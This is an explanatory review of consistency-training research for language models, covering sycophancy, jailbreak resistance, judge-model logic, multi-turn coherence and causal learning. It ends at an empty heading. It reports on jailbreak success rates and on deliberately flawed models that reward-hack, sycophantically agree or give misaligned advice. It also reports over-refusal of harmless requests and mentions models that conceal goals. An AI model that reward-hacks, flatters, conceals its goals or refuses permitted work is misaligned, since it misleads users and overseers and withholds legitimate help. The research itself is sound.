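Using the model's own responses as targets saves labels and can also avoid the loss of accuracy from imitating an older model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to imitate answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

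They also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. With ACT, that share fell only to 95.2%, but the jailbreaks still succeeded 52.2% of the time.

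In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues applied the method to two components inside each layer. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the MLP transforms the information at each token separately. Averaged over five models, training attention to match left 2% of the original bias on a set of sycophancy questions, and training the MLP to match left 19%. Both did substantially better than BCT, and scores on general tests barely moved. However, none of the methods worked on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, so these figures don't mean that sycophancy in general had almost disappeared.

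Training on any one of the internal targets also brought the others closer together, but BCT did not. Irpan and colleagues had found that internal states moved further apart during BCT while the answers became more consistent, so matching answers don't prove that a model processes the two prompts the same way.

Training against one fault can affect others. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B against jailbreaks, and its sycophancy fell by 58%. But the jailbreak success rate barely changed, going from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76% to 11% with the same model and prompts from the same dataset, so BCT's effect on jailbreaks seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the training examples. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma to stay calm under repeated rejection, jailbreaks succeeded 87% of the time, perhaps because the model had learned to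 keep engaging with a user who applied pressure.

### Logical relations

Logical consistency often requires answers that are different but compatible. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) presented an early method for training it. The method aims to make a model coherent, meaning that the statements it assigns high probability are compatible, and complete, meaning that it also assigns high probability to their implications.

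The method starts from a seed statement and has the model write other statements that follow from it or contradict it. From the false statement "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", for example, the model derives "The UK is famous for country music". Training then favours a compatible set of statements, which Pres and colleagues compare to one round of projection onto consistent answers. The seeds may come from a trusted source, from a user or from the model itself. The source matters because the method spreads the seed's claim, whether or not it is true.

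More recent work applies logic to judge models, which decide whether a response breaks a set of rules. Developers use their verdicts to evaluate and train other models. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, a judge's verdict on the whole set should match the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models did this, using 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

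The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had all 57. Judges were almost always more lenient when given the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all the rules.

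The researchers then trained Gemma 4 31B by reinforcement learning. They coded "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as 1/2 and "no" as 0. With $Y_i$ for the original model's separate verdict on rule $i$, the target and the reward for a verdict $\hat{Y}$ on the whole set are

$$a = \max_i Y_i, \qquad r = \hat{P}(\hat{Y} = a).$$

The reward is a probability because the separate verdicts can vary from one sample to the next. If they imply a violation in 80% of samples, "yes" gets a reward of 0.8 and "no" gets 0.2.

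On new conversations, training reduced the inconsistency rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, so the changes were mostly where the researchers wanted them. The average length of the model's reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and the model examined individual rules in more depth.

It is unclear whether the trained judge is more accurate, because nobody has an answer key for these rules. Combining separate verdicts can make a judge too strict. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 68% of conversations that break none of 57 rules. With two rules the figure is 4%. Some of the growth in inconsistency may therefore come from false alarms on individual rules, in which case the lenient verdict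 on the whole set is the better one. An inconsistency shows that one of the two must change, but not which, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set would be equally valid.

### Matching descriptions to behaviour

The same choice arises when a model's description of itself conflicts with what it does. *Self-CTRL* (June 2026) uses explanation training to change the description, behaviour training to change the behaviour, and a mixed version to change both. The model describes itself and performs the behaviour in separate sessions, so it can't tailor one to the other.

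In the first experiment, a model learned to produce flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, the training examples also stated the bias. For the rest, the model saw only flips and couldn't report the bias accurately. On 40 of these coins, its reports had an $R^2$ of −0.40 against the true biases, which is worse than always answering with the average of those biases.

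Explanation training then rewarded each reported bias with the log probability it assigned to the model's own flips. This is the logarithmic score, so the best report is the frequency with which the model produces heads. The $R^2$ on those 40 coins rose to 0.60. On ten other coins left out of this training, the match between the model's reports and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model trained on the true biases of the 40 coins. Agreement is a good substitute for labels here because the correct answer depends only on the model's own behaviour.

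In the second experiment, on refusals, Llama 3.1 8B described how it handled a type of request and responded to a request of that type. Copies of the model, prompted to adopt different ethical outlooks, then judged whether the response followed the description. To test the result, the researchers gave the descriptions to Gemini, which wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the descriptions were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training, 92% after explanation training and 62% after behaviour training.

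Behaviour training was better at reducing harmful responses. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. But refusals of ordinary, harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, which would be a serious nuisance in a product. Mixed training came close to the best result on both main tests. With it, Gemini's predictions were right for 91% of the requests Llama was supposed to refuse, and 3.5% of the HarmBench requests succeeded. General knowledge scores changed by no more than about two percentage points.

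The evidence that comparing descriptions with behaviour helps is stronger for explanation training than for behaviour training. A control that rewarded good behaviour without showing the judges any description did slightly better than behaviour training on Gemini's test. Ordinary feedback on single responses may therefore explain much of the improvement in behaviour.

Models became evasive here, a risk that Pres and colleagues had acknowledged. They often drifted towards saying that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is compatible with almost any response. The researchers discouraged this by prompting for specific conditions and using judges with conflicting outlooks, who tend to disagree when a rule is vague. To prevent blanket refusal, they also rewarded the model for engaging with requests. Even so, the training can miss rare behaviour that never appears in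 the samples.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Some researchers use agreement to produce labels for questions about the world. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training needs only to draw them out. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, takes unlabelled examples and searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this means a high value of

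$$\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other examples and their labels}\big).$$

The labels must also be logically consistent. Otherwise, the search could label every mathematical solution "correct", which would make each label easy to predict from the others. This requirement rules out that labeling when two solutions to the same problem reach different answers. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels as if people had written them.

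The researchers report that this matched or exceeded training on human labels in realistic settings. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

Consistency alone can't explain why the search finds the correct labels. Suppose the examples are pairs of contradictory statements, and the search labels one statement in each pair true and the other false. Swapping every label would still leave one statement in each pair labeled true and the other false, so the swapped labels would pass the same logical check. The model can assign the correct labels rather than the swapped ones only because it learned in pretraining what people call true.

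*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this point into a theory. It shows that internal coherence maximisation, debate between models and several other methods all optimise, exactly or approximately, for a high joint probability of the model's answers across contexts. A theorem in the paper states that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. The search uses no labels, but the paper describes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised because it depends on what the model learned earlier.

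A simple calculation shows when agreement is evidence of truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sampled answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If two samples agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability $p$. If two independent samples agree, their shared answer is correct with probability $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$. This is 0.84 at $p = 0.7$ but 0.31 at $p = 0.4$, so agreement makes an answer more credible in the first case and less credible in the second. This happens because two samples are more likely to agree on whichever answer the model gives more often, whether or not it is correct.

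Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the model repeats the same errors, even if it is usually right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, but always gives the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, it is right 87.5% of the time and its errors are independent. When two of its answers match, they are right only 74% of the time, and 94% of the wrong matches come from the questions it always gets wrong. Training on the matching answers would remove most of the random errors and reinforce the systematic ones.

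Comparing answers to different questions can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses, because a false answer may conflict with true answers to other questions. This works best when the errors are unrelated. If a model has learned a misconception along with its consequences, its false answers may predict one another as well as true ones would.

### Consistency training on flawed models

A behavioural fault can be as systematic as a factual one. David Demitri Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens to such faults in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They made 108 deliberately flawed models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave each model one of four flaws:

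- **Reward hacking:** exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it, such as writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an irrelevant clue, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive.
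- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five used the flawed model to write new training examples:

| Method | How it produces a training example |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average token probability |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three responses by different procedures and has a separate model choose one |
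| Multi-view consistency | Keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format |
| Self-refinement | Has the model write a draft and then improve it |
| Self-rewarding | Has the model score its own response and attaches the score |

Effects varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani mainly report how often training reduced a flaw. The table gives that share across all methods, then the average percentage-point change in the rate of flawed behaviour for ACT and BCT.

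| Flaw | Runs in which it fell | Change under ACT | Change under BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and it had no systematic effect on spurious correlations. It usually made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs across the five labelling methods, compared with 10% of runs with ACT and 35% with BCT.

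Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviour and removes unstable behaviour. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied widely. In training examples written by a small and a large Llama model, the two models' output distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The rise in sycophancy under BCT and ACT seems to contradict the earlier studies, which used both methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Chua, Irpan and their colleagues began with models that usually answered clean prompts soundly, while Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts. This explanation is plausible in general, but it doesn't obviously fit the paper's example, where the clean prompt only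 asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with. The implementation may also matter, because Africa and Mani's version of BCT differs slightly from the original by matching the probabilities of individual tokens under the two prompts.

### Selection and self-generated examples

Several of these methods generate a few responses and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this selection amplifies a flaw. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is flawed. If $\eta$ rises with the score, selection makes flawed responses more common, and choosing from more candidates strengthens the effect. If $\eta$ falls, selection makes them less common, and if it is constant, selection doesn't change how common they are.

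For example, suppose half of all responses get a high score, and 60% of those are flawed, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A response chosen at random is flawed half the time. With three candidates, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the selected response is flawed 57.5% of the time. This figure can't exceed 60%, however many candidates there are.

In the experiments, $\eta$ varied little for most combinations of method and flaw, usually by less than ten percentage points. Selection should therefore have had little effect, yet training often changed the models' behaviour considerably. In a test on reward hacking, generating one response and keeping it worked as well as or better than choosing among several. With a single response, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22 percentage points, and self-confidence reduced it by 17.

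For reward hacking and emergent misalignment, training on self-generated examples seems to matter more than how the method selects them. The prompts and response style differ from the data that created the flaw, and further training on these examples may weaken a fragile behavior. Replacing some of them with responses from the original, unflawed 8-billion-parameter model reduced reward hacking further, but using responses from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the training less effective.

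Sycophancy is an exception. When the researchers trained models on only the most likely response to each prompt, without scoring or revising it, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average. It rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Selection or revision therefore seems to contribute to sycophancy, though Africa and Mani say there is still no complete causal explanation.

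Consistency training also made the flawed models more likely to comply with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which scores such compliance from 0 to 1, their average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only whether reward hacking had fallen would have missed this.

The study's main limit is that the researchers induced the flaws themselves, using only about 20 training examples to induce sycophancy in most models. Flaws that arise during ordinary training may be more or less stable. The results also depend on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. At 70 billion parameters, it eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, although the researchers had only one run per setting at that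 size. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for new faults afterwards, at the size the developer intends to release. They did not test models that deliberately conceal their goals. They expect this flaw to be stable, so consistency training might reinforce it.

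## Coherence across a long conversation

Consistency training usually compares the answers a model gives to separate prompts. In a conversation, however, each answer becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so an early mistake can affect every later answer.

Developers typically train assistants with a reward for the next reply alone. Let $h_t$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $a_t$ the model's reply and $R$ a score for the finished conversation. The usual objective and its alternative are

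$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(h_t, a_t)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(h_T, a_T)\big],$$

where $T$ is the last turn. Under the usual objective, nothing that happens after a reply can change its reward. Suppose a user asks for a 35-minute playlist without naming any artists. If the model guesses, a judge might rate the reply 0.8, but the user ends up with a suitable playlist only half the time. If it asks which artists the user likes, the judge might give 0.5, but 90% of the conversations succeed. The usual reward favours the guess, and a reward for the whole conversation favours the question. The usual reward also has no term that compares a reply with one from ten turns earlier, although a careful judge might notice a contradiction.

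Pretraining doesn't fill this gap, because teacher forcing gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

### Revealing a task piece by piece

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when the details of a task arrive over several turns. They split 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces. One problem begins with the question of how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the models also received the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the pieces in one message.

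The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with ten runs per instruction. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the task was split across several messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics. When all the pieces came in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring was lenient, because a conversation on a task with a right answer counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct.

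Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' 90th-percentile scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between their 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A model could often still solve the task, but might succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. Setting the sampling temperature to zero almost removed this variation for single messages but left a gap of about 30 points in conversations.

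Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on these attempts. In a sense, the models were too consistent, because they kept their own guesses instead of revising them to fit what the user had said. Restating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it reached when it received all the requirements in a single message at the start.

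### Results on newer models

The effect has shrunk but not disappeared. Laban's team found an average drop of 33% for models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues reported drops of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. They limited each output to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

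Two other studies disagree about the size of the effect: *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). The table gives accuracy when the user gave the whole task at once and when the user revealed it gradually.

| Study | Model | Task | All at once | Gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
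| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | School mathematics | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Database queries | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | School mathematics | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Search | 65.0% | 46.0% |

The newer model may account for some of the difference, but the conversations also differed. Tack and colleagues added information only twice after the first message, whereas Liu and colleagues used the full set of pieces. GPT-5.5 did worse when users changed their minds. With six changes, including revised details and switches to a related task, its accuracy on mathematics fell to 80.5%. Switching tasks had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 87.5% on its own.

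All these users were simulated. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, however.

Liu and colleagues argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, and that larger models can't fix this because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The second claim doesn't fit the experiment, since the user has stated every requirement by the last turn and models do well when they get the same information all at once. Their remedy, which has a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, is more persuasive. It raised GPT-5.2's average on four tasks from 48.5% to 72.6%. But rewriting also removes the model's earlier answers, so we can't tell from the improvement whether misreading or reliance on those answers caused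 the failures.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a model's earlier replies by replacing all but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. It rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software, but fell by 13 on coding, where earlier drafts probably contained useful work. A model's own replies are therefore part of the problem on some tasks, but deleting them all is a poor general solution.

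### Planned dialogues and rewards that look ahead

One way to train a model to stay coherent is to have it imitate coherent conversations. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5 72B to write about 15,000 of them. For each conversation, Qwen first wrote all the user's questions, following one of nine patterns, such as moving from diagnosing a problem to improving a solution. It then wrote all the answers in one pass, so that early answers could take later questions into account.

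Three small models fine-tuned on these dialogues received higher average consistency scores than copies trained on four other datasets. Their lead was only 3–5% over the best of the four, and the 20–30% reported in the abstract is close to their lead over the weakest. One of the two judge models had also generated the dialogues, which may have raised the scores of the models trained on them.

Planning makes the examples coherent, but it also leaves out the situation in which models lose track of the conversation. The user's questions are written before any of the answers, so the user never reacts to a mistake. A model trained to imitate these dialogues is trained on many good conversations but gets no practice at recovering from its own wrong guesses.

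Reinforcement learning can provide that practice. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply for its estimated effect on the outcome. In the playlist example, the question would receive a higher reward than the guess. The method improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines. In a study with 201 people, it increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

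More recent work changes the training conversations and the reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) criticises CollabLLM for training on fixed conversation logs, which don't contain the situations that the trained model will create. It proposes training in live exchanges with a simulated user. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) combines a reward for task success with a penalty for the number of turns and message length, which should discourage a model from asking too many questions.

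Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models not to answer prematurely in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. They simulate conversations in which the user reveals a question piece by piece, and they reward only the model's last reply. If the user has revealed every piece, a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If some pieces are missing, only abstaining earns it. Training begins with complete questions and splits them into more pieces as the model improves, because correct answers after long conversations are too rare at first for the model to learn from. Performance in multi-turn conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. But this training doesn't teach a model to ask good questions, because the user reveals the next piece whatever the model says.

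### Keeping simulated users in character

Rewards based on simulated future turns are reliable only if the simulated users behave realistically. In earlier work on training AI teachers, the simulated students were easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so the teachers could earn rewards without teaching better. Similarly, simulated patients with depression often became cheerful after a few turns.

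Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, developed three measures of this drift. Let $P$ be the description of the persona, $r_t$ the simulated user's line at turn $t$, and $J(x, y)$ a judge model's verdict, 1 if $x$ and $y$ are compatible and 0 if not. The first two measures are

$$C_{\text{persona}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{lines}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\, \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

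Persona agreement is the share of lines that fit the persona description. Agreement between lines is stricter than an average, because a line scores zero if it contradicts even one earlier line. For the third measure, a model uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the persona after each turn, such as whether the patient feels comfortable in crowds. The score is the share of answers that match the description.

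A simulated user can avoid contradicting itself and still often depart from the persona it was given. In open-ended conversation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 for agreement between its lines but only 0.62 for agreement with its persona.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning to play a conversation partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient receiving mental health support. They rewarded each line for persona agreement alone, the measure they considered closest to human judgement and least demanding to compute. The persona score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, and stayed high in longer conversations. In the abstract, they describe the result as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but that figure seems to come from the largest of these increases.

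The researchers didn't train an assistant with this reward or against the improved users, so both uses remain untested. The reward would suit things an assistant should keep fixed, such as a developer's instructions or a rule the user sets at the start. It suits factual answers much less well, because if an assistant says that Tchaikovsky composed a concerto and later corrects this to Max Bruch, the correction scores zero for agreement between lines. A patient persona that gradually improves during therapy would also lose reward. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified change.

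### Pushback and evidence

A coherent model should keep its answer when a user questions it without giving a reason, but change it if, a few turns later, the user produces a reliable source that contradicts it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests Bayes' rule as an ideal for how far new information should move a belief.

If a model is 80% sure of its answer, and users question right answers 20% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, its confidence after the pushback should be

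$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57.$$

The model should keep the answer but express less confidence in it. If the user merely repeats the objection, confidence should hardly change, because someone who has objected once is likely to do so again whether or not the answer is right. A model that counted the repetition as new evidence would lower its confidence to 31% and abandon its answer. If the user instead supplies a source that is 20 times more likely to turn up when the answer is wrong than when it is right, confidence should fall from 57% to about 6%, and the model should change its answer.

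Rewarding a model for repeating its first answer would teach it to ignore users who cite a source as well as those who merely push back. A consistency function could instead require the same answer only until new evidence arrives, but the judge would then have to recognise which messages contain evidence.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviours in four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one, sometimes presented as the user's own opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

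| Model | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer, reference note | Corrected a wrong answer, note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Neither rate is enough alone, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly in the first column and zero in the other two. Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones with the help of a note.

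Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO. Training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on fact-checking questions cut its rate of giving up right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut its rate of correcting wrong answers from a note by 53.7 points. Training on both behaviours together worked better, though the researchers counted seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset in which the two still failed to improve together. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same joint training improved both, reducing Llama 3.1's yielding by 46.9 points and raising its correction rate by 13.5.

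The trade-off may arise because the two behaviours depend on many of the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues traced each behaviour to particular neurons and attention heads and found substantial overlap. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* similarly reports that reducing sycophancy without specifying how much weight the user's information should get made models less responsive to context in general. Yielding to unsupported challenges doesn't seem to bring a compensating benefit. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

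Ma and colleagues tested pressure and evidence in separate conversations. When both occur in one conversation, a model that has resisted the pressure already has its own defence of the answer in its context when the evidence arrives. Models often rely too heavily on their earlier attempts, so one that passes both separate tests could still fail when evidence follows pressure. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining, in which the model writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. It can then weigh whatever the user adds against its recorded reasons for the answer.

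## What a text predictor can learn about cause and effect

How much a piece of information should change an answer depends partly on how that information arose. For example, a falling barometer needle can signal a storm, but not if someone pushed it down by hand. Some critics argue that a model trained only to predict text can't learn the difference between observing something and bringing it about, because the text shows which things go together but never what happens when somebody acts. They rely on a theorem about what observations can reveal and an assumption about what text contains.

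### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose half the patients with some illness have a severe form of it, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The table shows what happens to 100 patients.

| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 severe | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 50 mild | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
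| All 100 | 50 | 29 (58%) | 50 | 31 (62%) |

Treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones because doctors gave the treatment mostly to the sickest people, although it raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both severity groups. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets treated and who recovers.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. At the observational level, we use one fact to estimate how likely another is. For example, if we learn that a patient had the treatment, we can put their chance of recovery at 58%.

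An interventional question asks what would follow from an action, such as treating everyone. That action doesn't change how many people are severely ill, so we average the recovery rates over all patients, not only over those whom doctors chose to treat:

$$P(R \mid \mathrm{do}(T=1)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(R \mid T=1, s) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

The "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside. The same calculation for treating no one gives 50%.

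A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened. For example, would a severely ill patient who went untreated and didn't recover have recovered with treatment?

A structural causal model answers questions at all three levels. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a background term that stands for everything else:

$$S = U_S, \qquad T = f_T(S, U_T), \qquad R = f_R(S, T, U_R)$$

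To intervene on treatment, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. To compute a counterfactual, we first work out which background terms fit what happened to the patient, then change the treatment and recompute the outcome with those terms.

For example, let $U_R$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose a patient recovers if $U_R$ is below the rate in the table. A severely ill patient who didn't recover without treatment must have a number above 0.3. Treatment would have helped if the number is also below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Suppose instead that severely ill patients who get the treatment recover if their number is above 0.5. They still recover half the time, so every experiment, even a perfect clinical trial, gives the same results as before, but the answer to the counterfactual question becomes 0.5/0.7, or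 71%. In this version, the treatment cures some people and harms others.

### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that complete knowledge at one level of the causal hierarchy is almost never enough to answer every question at the level above. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Parrots* that purely observational data, the lowest level, therefore can't determine the effects of actions without added causal assumptions.

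The table of patients also fits a different causal story. Suppose doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the records give each patient's severity a week later. The treatment makes people worse, so 80% of treated patients are severely ill by then, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The records would look the same, but under this story 58% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, and 62% if no one were.

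A million more records wouldn't show which story is true, because the records would look the same under both. The theorem therefore rules out inferring effects from observations alone, but adding knowledge about causes can make the inference possible. For example, anyone who knows that severity came first, and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery, can calculate the 70% and the 50% from the table.

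*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Pearl applying this reasoning to machine learning. Pearl argues that a system that optimises some property of observed data stays at the observational level, whatever its objective. If he is right, replacing next-token prediction with another objective on the same data would not move a model beyond that level.

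*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the argument. It argues that models train on factual questions, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2, and so can't generalise to questions that change a premise, such as whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were prime.

Both versions depend on the false assumption that training data contain only observations or only factual questions. Corpora also contain reports of clinical trials, accounts of how programmers tracked down a bug, and speculation about what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way.

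### The dispute over causal parrots

Suppose a journal article reports that 70% of patients recovered in the treated half of a randomised trial and 50% in the other half. Predicting those figures from the preceding words is an observational task, because it only requires learning what usually follows in such texts. But a reader can use the figures to answer an interventional question about medicine, which is how much giving the treatment changes the chance of recovery.

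Zečević and colleagues call this a possible loophole in the theorem. They define one causal model as "meta" to another if observations of the first can be used to answer interventional questions about the second. Here the first model describes how people write about medicine, and the second describes medicine itself. A text predictor can thus learn from an encyclopedia that altitude affects temperature, even if its training data contains no thermometer readings.

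"Causal Parrots" concludes that language models are not causal. It conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it kept the training loss low. Such a "causal parrot" would also repeat false causal claims, since people write those too.

Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the corpus, showing that repeating them is the best policy under the training loss, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only the last, on GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models of the time. The answers were erratic. For example, GPT-3 produced noticeably different causal graphs when the researchers reworded the question.

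One of their own results is hard to explain as repetition. They told the models that one thing causes another, which causes a third, and asked whether the first causes the third. Some questions used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got all 15 questions right, including the six about invented things. Its training data would not have included what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have combined the facts in the prompt. Combining stated facts is still much easier than working out causes from data.

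The label "not causal" also fits badly with the paper's own definitions. Zečević and colleagues say that a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. By that standard, a model that has learned the trial result is causal about this treatment. The remaining dispute is about cases that nobody has written about, such as a new drug without a published trial, where a model can't rely on a remembered fact but might be able to use a method.

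### Learning how to experiment

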